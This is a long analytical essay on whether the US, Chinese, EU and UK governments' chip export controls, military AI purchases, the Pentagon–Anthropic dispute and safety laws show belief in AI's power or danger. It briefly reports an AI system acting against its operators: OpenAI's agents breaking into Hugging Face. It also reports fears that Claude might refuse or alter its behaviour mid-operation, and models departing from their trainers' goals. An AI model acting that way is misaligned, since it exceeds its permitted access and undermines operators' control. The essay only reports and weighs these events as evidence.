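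The Trump administration never enforced the AI diffusion rule. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The replacement took eighteen months. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips, but they appeared able to rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

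The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that sells large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for most sales to five countries where the Bureau thinks chips are likely to be diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule formally rescinds the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

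As examples of what it fears, the Bureau lists cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, more effective weapons, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation, but not loss of control. The document calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, but only because an executive order had changed the government's term for it.

An American company needs no licence to fill a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia's best chips, provided that it meets reporting requirements and doesn't rent large amounts of the capacity to Chinese firms. If officials had been worried about what a very capable model might do by itself, the owner's nationality would have mattered much less to them than the amount of computing power. The danger from a rival is enough to explain the exemption. A limit that also applied to American laboratories, or one that Washington and Beijing accepted together, would be evidence that officials feared AI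 itself, but the chip rules contain neither.

The timing of the November rule may have had little to do with anyone's view of AI. The Bureau issued it three days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports of affairs, including one with a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities are investigating for allegedly diverting chips to China. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump lobbied for him. Officials had tolerated the rentals for years, but now they had to respond to a scandal.

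US officials also disagreed with one another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split between agencies. Anyone inferring beliefs from the chip controls therefore has to ask which officials wanted each step.

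### Selling the H20 and the H200

The same government has also loosened the controls. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with the October 2023 limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then allowed it that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) notes that the administration permitted sales of the much more capable H200 about half a year later.

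Trump announced in December 2025 that he had agreed with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with the American government taking 25 per cent. The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which stayed off limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In January the Bureau began to judge each application separately instead of presuming that it would refuse. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers or reduce the supply available to them, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.

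By 11 May the Bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 of these chips and their AMD equivalents to Chinese-linked companies, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The figures come from a House committee and appear in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

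Few of the chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, so his testimony doesn't show that he was reluctant to allow them.

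Sales, including those of related chips, then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). It did not publicly explain why.

In early December 2026, Washington still permits H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia isn't making any. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, says that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Two House committees, however, want an export-control law by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee has said that it will subpoena Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*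 (2026).

### Whether the sales show doubt about AI's power

The approvals look like evidence that the people who granted them doubt AI's power. If AI will decide who wins the next war, it seems absurd to sell a rival hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of them to companies with links to its army. There are several replies to this argument, some much better than others.

The weakest explanation for the approvals is that the sales earn money for the government. Its 25% share of the $2.4 billion in sales from the best three months so far comes to $600 million, while it spends about $7 trillion a year. Nobody who expected AI to settle the balance of power would trade that away for such a sum. The money matters far more to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for the change. Pressure from a valuable company could explain the approvals whatever officials believed about AI,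 and Democrats in Congress are investigating whether it did. WXXI News reported that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked whether national security "is for sale or was for sale". Huang confirmed that the White House had solicited a reported $25 million donation from Nvidia for its new ballroom, but this doesn't establish that the company got anything in return.

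Trade bargaining is a more plausible motive, since Trump presented the H200 decision as an agreement with Xi. A president could think AI very important and still allow sales of an older chip to get something he wanted more. But Beijing soon restricted purchases of the H200, so it can't have valued the concession highly.

Officials have defended the sales by stressing that they keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick said in July 2025 that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to it. When the January rule came out, Kessler said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang told Congress on 1 December that a ban on all sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). Huang has an obvious financial interest in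 saying so, but the argument should still be answered on its merits.

Whether refusing American chips helps China depends on how long the contest lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that China can buy American chips that provide 100 units of computing power a year, but its own chip makers then lose their customers and never catch up. If China refuses the American chips, its own makers supply 60 units in the first year and 30 per cent more each year after that.

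| Total computing power acquired by the end of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying American chips | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| Using only Chinese chips | 60 | 138 | 239 | 371 | 543 |

An American official who expects AI to decide the contest with China within four years should refuse to sell it chips, because the sales would give China more computing power during those years. An official who expects a longer contest has a reason to sell, even though she also believes in AI's power. The approvals of chip sales are therefore evidence that officials do not expect AI to be decisive soon, but not that they doubt it will eventually be.

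The growth rate matters as much as the deadline. If American controls on chip-making machines held the growth of Chinese production to 10 per cent a year, Chinese chips would not come out ahead until the eleventh year, and selling would help China for a decade. The argument for selling chips to keep China dependent is therefore weakest if the machine controls work. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June that those controls were crucial to keeping the American lead. Officials who agree with him about the machines need another reason to sell the chips.

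The sales are also slight evidence that the sellers do not believe AI is dangerous. Someone who thought that any sufficiently capable system might escape control would be uneasy about more computing power in any country, including a friendly one, and so would be a little less likely to sell.

### China's reluctance to buy

China's conduct raises the same puzzle, since a state that expected AI to decide its future should want every chip it can get. Yet in January Chinese officials told some technology companies that they would approve purchases of the H200 only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to a report in The Information relayed by Deccan Chronicle. In May the ten Chinese companies that Washington had cleared to buy the chip held back after guidance from Beijing, Engadget reported. By August Beijing was granting import licences case by case, and most of each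 company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited by Financial Express in November.

One explanation follows from the table. If Beijing expects a long contest, it should accept less computing power now to help its own chip makers. Chinese officials would then be reluctant to buy on the same assumption that makes American officials want to sell. James thinks the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia in any case, because Chinese chips had already taken over the Chinese market. The requirement to keep most of the chips abroad fits well with the aim of helping Chinese chip makers, because it let Chinese companies use American computing power in foreign data centres while data centres in China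 kept buying Chinese chips. It also means that Beijing gave up less computing power than the chips waiting in Hong Kong suggest.

Chinese officials reportedly also worried that the H200 might contain hidden vulnerabilities, since the chips had to pass through American territory for Washington to collect its 25 per cent. The danger they feared was from a rival that could spy on or disable machines China depended on.

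Neither motive involves a fear of AI itself. A government worried about loss of control would have no reason to prefer Chinese chips, because a system that escapes its operators is equally dangerous whichever country made its processors. Beijing's decision to limit American chips and promote its own is evidence that it wants AI without depending on the United States. But protecting a domestic industry is also ordinary economic policy, which China pursues in sectors that nobody expects to transform the world. China's limits are therefore weaker evidence of belief in AI's power than the American controls, which sacrificed sales to slow a rival down.

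### Buying time for safety

One argument for chip controls starts from belief in AI's danger. A laboratory that is barely ahead of its rivals can't stop to make its models safer without losing the lead, but one that is two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be eighteen months ahead. If chip controls slow the rivals, the leader can pause with less risk of losing its lead.

Amodei made this case in January 2026 in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that denying chips and chip-making machines to authoritarian states for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. His September plan combined a slowdown with restrictions on chip sales for the same reason. In December, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that he still opposed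 selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. His case also rests partly on the danger from a rival.

Little of the time since the first controls in October 2022 seems to have been used for caution. The 30 major model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied all came after those controls, more than half of them in 2025. The five largest American spenders on data centres more than doubled their capital expenditure between 2022 and 2025. Washington did not use the controls as an occasion to limit American laboratories, and Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown outright. Anthropic clearly gave up some of its lead when it postponed pretraining its next model, but it did so more than four years after the first controls.

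This record doesn't refute the argument. The laboratories might have moved even faster with Chinese competitors closer behind, and nobody can observe that alternative. Chinese companies were also renting American chips abroad for much of the period, so the controls may never have produced a lead large enough for anyone to feel safe slowing down. Huang would add that the controls shortened the lead by helping Huawei, a Chinese company that makes AI chips. Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* reported that he has also argued that anyone who cares about AI safety must be willing to talk to China. If controls make Beijing less willing to agree to shared limits, they could reduce safety even while they gain time. But China might also take talks more seriously if it were further behind.

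The argument also depends on two groups acting together. Officials in Washington decide how far behind China falls, while the laboratories decide whether to use that time to pause. Each laboratory has American competitors, whom export controls don't slow down. A lead over China allows a pause, but it gives a careless company no reason to take one. An executive's support for chip controls reveals little about whether she fears AI, since the controls restrict her foreign competitors and not her own company.

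## Military use of AI

Governments that use chip controls to keep AI out of a rival's armed forces are also putting it into their own. Their purchases show what they hope it will do. Any fear of AI itself is more likely to show in the limits they place on their own systems.

### What the armed forces have bought

In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. Maven, its software for finding targets, began in 2017 as a project to recognise objects in drone footage. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its contract with Palantir for the current version to about $1.3 billion, and NATO's military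 command bought a version. The Pentagon also asked Congress for $13.4 billion for drones and other autonomous systems for the 2026 fiscal year.

American forces have used general-purpose AI in war as well. Anthropic's model Claude was used in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Al Jazeera reporting cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It also supported operations in the Iran war, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

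China publishes much less about its military use of AI. Its leaders have called for "intelligentised" warfare since 2019, but the defence budget has no public line for AI, so outsiders rely on procurement notices. CSET estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. It later collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the military had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a tool for intelligence work.

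### How little a purchase proves

An army can have reason to buy chatbots without expecting AI to be revolutionary. If the Pentagon spent the full $800 million of its four agreements in one year, that would be about $270 for each person with access to GenAI.mil, and a few saved hours per person would repay it. The $13.4 billion for autonomous systems is a larger commitment, but it is only about 1.3 per cent of a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. Much of it buys drones, which had proved effective in Ukraine with little AI on board.

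The purchases are therefore good evidence that officials find AI useful, but weak evidence that they expect it to transform the balance of power. Armies, like companies, may also buy AI they doubt will work, because they fear being the only ones without it.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force and described military AI as a race. This suggests a stronger belief in AI's power than buying licences does, because small savings could more easily explain buying licences than reorganising an army around a technology. But a strategy document takes little effort to write, and a secretary of war has reasons to sound ambitious.

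### Three things to fear from a military AI

Armed forces restrict their own AI, but whether a restriction shows that they believe AI is dangerous depends on what it is meant to prevent.

| Fear | What goes wrong | If the model becomes more capable | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI | It tries to follow the order and fails, for example by mistaking a bus for a tank | The fear usually shrinks | Testing, human checks |
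| Abused AI | It follows a bad order well, for example to spy on the whole population | The fear grows | Laws, limits on use |
| Loss of control | It acts against its operators' intentions and they can't stop it | The fear grows | Containment, monitoring, limits on the system's own abilities |

People can fear unreliable AI without believing that AI is powerful. Fear that governments will abuse AI does follow from that belief, much as fear of a rival does, because AI has to work to make a government more dangerous to its citizens. Most military restraint concerns unreliability and abuse.

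### Weapons that choose their own targets

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

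The stated purpose of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or things the operators did not mean to hit. Developers have to test weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask the operator before continuing. The 2023 revision also adopted the Pentagon's AI principles, one of which is that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

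An off switch would matter as much to someone worried about a faulty sensor as to someone who feared loss of control, and armies demanded ways to abort a missile long before anyone worried about superintelligence. The directive is thus evidence of a serious fear of malfunction. It contains no precautions against a system that might hide its behaviour during a test or resist being switched off. Such precautions would distinguish a fear of losing control from a fear of malfunction.

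The 2023 version was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in its own agreement with the Pentagon, but the institutions around it have weakened. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing of weapons from 94 people to 46, expecting to save about $300 million a year. In his January 2026 strategy, he listed testing and certification among the obstacles to faster adoption and told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning that an AI system's goals differ somewhat from what its makers want.

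China has referred to loss of control more directly. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Chinese diplomats listed five features that a weapon must have before they would consider banning it. Two of these were that nobody could terminate the device once it had started, and that it could teach itself and expand its abilities beyond human expectations. No army was building a weapon with all five features, so a ban would not have required China to give anything up, and the proposal is weak evidence of what China feared. Chinese officers and defence researchers, writing for their colleagues, have mostly worried about reliability. CSET's review of 59 of their articles found doubts about whether AI systems were trustworthy, secure against attack and understandable to their users.

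### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the leaders of the two countries had said so together. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Congress wrote a similar principle into law in December 2024.

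An accidental nuclear war would kill the leaders' own families and citizens, so it is fully the kind of catastrophe that belief in danger refers to. But neither leader gave anything up by making the statement, because no president or general secretary wants to hand his most important decision to a machine. He would refuse even if he thought the machine never made mistakes, because the decision is the source of his power. The statement also didn't define control or provide for inspections.

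A commitment that also covered the stages before the decision to use nuclear weapons would have meant giving up more. AI could sort radar and satellite data, judge whether an attack is under way and rank the possible responses, leaving the president a few minutes to approve a conclusion he can't check. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would help his command process information faster but would never make the decision. If either state had given up faster warning of an attack because it didn't trust AI, that would be strong evidence that it feared AI was unreliable, but not that it feared AI had goals of its own.

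### Claude and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is more informative because both sides gave something up. The fullest account of the negotiations is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed some uses that its public terms forbid, including some offensive cyber operations. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work under these terms.

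In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei said Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given what a mistake could do. With surveillance, he worried mainly about abuse, partly because AI makes possible what existing law "was not written to address". In January 2026 he also wrote of the danger of "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

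Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the company could have no veto over the military. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a designation normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said it had kept similar limits, but the published text ruled out autonomous weapons only where law or policy already required human control. Amodei called OpenAI's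 safeguards "safety theater" in a message to staff.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote the justification. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

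Two courts have since reached opposite results, partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking out, and found that the company could not access a model once it was deployed. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation doesn't require a supplier to be malicious, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), though the dissenting judge thought it did. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during operations, because it had once refused to answer questions from researchers at a federal agency.

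Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. Lin's injunction blocks the broader ban, but the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from its own contracts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

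### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and its share prospectus puts government contracts at less than 1 per cent of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Anthropic could afford to lose those contracts, but the threat to its business with other customers was far more serious. It told Lin's court that the full set of sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it in alarm.

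A costly signal should be judged by what the sender expected to lose when sending it. Anthropic knew on 26 February that the designation was coming. It may have expected to win in court, and it did win a temporary injunction a month later. Refusing also had benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps within days, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company. Anthropic competes for researchers who worry about AI, and it might have lost some of them by giving in. Even so, risking billions of dollars for two clauses is hard to explain as publicity, especially as Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

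The refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they said about these two uses, but much weaker evidence that they fear loss of control. An executive who thought AI would always obey its operators could refuse to help a government watch its whole population because an obedient AI would do it effectively, and one who thought Claude was not competent enough for war could refuse the weapons. Anthropic had also permitted offensive cyber operations, where an agent that stopped following its instructions could spread across networks. That doesn't show indifference to loss of control, because Claude might only have assisted human hackers, and Anthropic agreed to this use before the summer's attacks by AI agents.

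The court record contains one link to loss of control. Lin accepted as undisputed that models like Claude can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. A weapon that failed in this way would be hard to place in a single row of the table above. But the limits Anthropic defended applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude and did not restrict how capable a model Anthropic would build.

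### What the ban cost the Pentagon

The Pentagon risked losing access to a system it was using in a war. Hegseth allowed up to six months to replace Claude, which suggests that some units depended on it. Trade groups for government contractors complained about terminated contracts and disrupted work. If Hegseth had thought Claude decisive, giving it up over two clauses would have been reckless. He told Amodei that he had many other vendors, so his conduct fits a belief that AI matters greatly and that several companies can supply it.

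The official reason reflected distrust of Anthropic more than belief in AI's danger. Michael described a machine that might act against its operators in battle, but in his account the threat came from Anthropic, through its training of the model, and the remedy was to buy from someone else. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. An official who feared all such models would have had to restrict OpenAI's and Google's too, but the Pentagon was asking those companies to drop their own restrictions.

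Lin doubted that the Pentagon really feared even Anthropic. If it had expected sabotage, it would not have threatened to compel the company to supply the software, or continued negotiating with it afterwards. In April, the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Mythos, another Anthropic model. The appeals court did not share Lin's doubts, and the Pentagon's case can be made without alleging sabotage. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier who keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that an army can't plan around.

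The Pentagon also said that it had no interest in the disputed uses. The radio station WFMD quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying in February that the department did not want AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, accepting the two clauses would have given up little that it planned to do. What it refused to accept was a private company's right to set the limits. (Michael has since described the restrictions much more broadly, as covering battlefield management and weapons development, which doesn't match the two limits in the court record.)

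In November an "America First" think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon against Anthropic in the appeals court by citing the company's own statements about the threats advanced AI poses to the world, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). Such statements are therefore slightly riskier for the company to make, which makes them a little more credible.

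### Using what one fears

If a government gives AI to three million people and uses it in war, we can conclude that it isn't afraid of those systems, because it wouldn't deploy them so widely if it thought they were likely to seize its network. But people who fear loss of control mostly fear later, more capable systems, and a government's use of current systems is little evidence of whether it fears those.

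A general who fears an AI system may still use it because she fears falling behind more. Suppose, with invented figures, that adopting the system adds a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster, which she counts as a loss of 1,000, and that refusing it adds a 20 per cent chance of losing a war, which she counts as a loss of 50. Her expected loss is 5 if she adopts and 10 if she refuses, so she adopts. A colleague who sees no chance of disaster makes the same choice, so an observer can't tell from their choices which of them fears the system. Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment has the same form as her calculation, because he ranks one risk above another without denying that the second exists.

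The two generals would disagree about precautions that have only a small drawback. Suppose a test programme has a drawback of 0.5 on the same scale and halves the chance of disaster. It would reduce the first general's expected loss from disaster by 2.5 but would not reduce the second's. Fear of falling behind explains why the first general deploys the system, but it does not explain why she would cut the tests, unless they take so long that the enemy gains the lead.

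The cuts to the testing office are therefore better evidence of the Pentagon's beliefs than its use of chatbots. They were expected to save 0.03 per cent of the defence budget, too little to matter to anyone who thought the weapons might cause a catastrophe. Hegseth also wanted speed, and he may have thought the armed services' own testers would do the work. The cuts still make it less likely that he feared the systems he was buying, whether because they might be unreliable or because they might do something worse.

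## Government rules and spending against AI accidents and loss of control

Private companies build most of the AI that might go wrong, so a government that feared AI itself would have reason to restrain its own developers as well as its rivals. It might also pay people to test developers' models and prepare for an emergency. Belief in AI's power alone explains these acts less easily than it explains chip controls. How strongly these acts indicate fear of AI depends on what the government gives up and whose companies it restrains.

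### Rules for developers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can test a model, order its withdrawal and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction.

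Someone who believed only in AI's power would have little reason to put loss of control on that list. But most of the companies that train such models are American or Chinese, and the EU has few of its own, the best known being the French company Mistral. The Act also exempts military AI. European governments have therefore shown that they take loss of control seriously enough to regulate it when most of the burden falls on foreign companies.

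The EU has also postponed part of the Act. An amending law that took effect in July moved the duties for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The postponed duties mainly concern discrimination and faulty products, for example in software that screens job applicants. The law did not delay the rules on systemic risk, which already applied. These choices would fit a government that wanted to help its companies but still worried about catastrophe, although leaving existing rules alone was also easier.

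Some American states regulate AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law lists a model evading its developer's control as one way this could happen. New York's RAISE Act, which builds on California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

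These laws are better evidence than the European rules in one respect, because they apply to the states' own industry. But they require little. New York's fines stop at $3 million for a repeated violation, while the EU could fine a company with revenue of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion. Neither state law limits how capable a model may be. Legislators could support them because they saw a small chance of catastrophe or only because they wanted to look responsible.

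Illinois's Senate Bill 315 also covers frontier developers, and Governor JB Pritzker has said that the state should listen "when experts and industry leaders sound the alarm bell". The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, which quotes him, also cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI will destroy humanity and another 46 per cent thought it moderately or significantly likely. A politician may act on the fears of experts or voters without sharing them.

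### A federal law that does not yet exist

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

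That clause makes support for the bill hard to interpret. A legislator might vote for it because they fear AI and want national safety rules, or because they think the fears are overblown and want to remove stricter state rules. An earlier draft by the same two members would have frozen state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

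Trahan has since rewritten the clause so that stricter state laws would stay in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she also plans audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Such audits would do little for consumers, so a law that required them and let auditors stop the work would be strong evidence of belief in AI's danger. So far the audits are only Trahan's proposal, and Obernolte has not agreed to her changes.

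### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026 six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord with the president in which they promised internal controls, audits and supervision by their boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Three days before the signing, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

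On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. By then it also "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body.

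The controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models" and ensure that they don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Officials agreed to that wording a few months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so they evidently think that AI systems can act against their operators' intentions. It is less clear how much this worries them, since the accord requires no public money, includes no penalty and lets each company choose its own auditor. Trump signed it five weeks before congressional elections in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). He could have signed it to reassure voters even if he had no fear of AI himself.

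A frightened president might also have stopped at a voluntary accord. Martin points out that AI investment is now so large a part of the American economy that any commercially harmful decision by the leading laboratories would probably affect the whole economy. A president who sees a real but modest danger might therefore decide that binding limits would do too much economic damage, just as a sincere laboratory can decide that it would lose too much by delaying. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology and called it "almost completely good", but added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

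### Money for safety and money for power

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful models, often before their release. In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for it in the Budget's AI package, along with £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two programmes to defend computer networks (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, adds these up to £415 million for AI security, compared with £140 million for developing British AI companies.

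On these figures, the British government put three times as much new money into AI security as into its own AI industry. But most of the £415 million is for defending against people who misuse AI, or for using AI to find disease outbreaks and software flaws. AISI's funding is the part closest to loss of control, though AISI also tests whether models could help criminals and terrorists. The table compares AISI's funding with public money for computing power and military technology, and includes the nearest equivalents in Canada and the United States.

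| Money for a safety institute | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: extra £120 million, 2026 | Extra £140 million for British AI companies, 2026 | 1 to 1.2 |
| | £400 million for Army drones, 2026 | 1 to 3.3 |
| | £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, 2025 | 1 to 6.3 |
| Canada: C$50 million over five years, 2024 | C$2 billion for computing power, 2024 | 1 to 40 |
| United States: up to $10 million, 2024 | $13.4 billion requested for autonomous military systems, 2026 | 1 to 1,340 |

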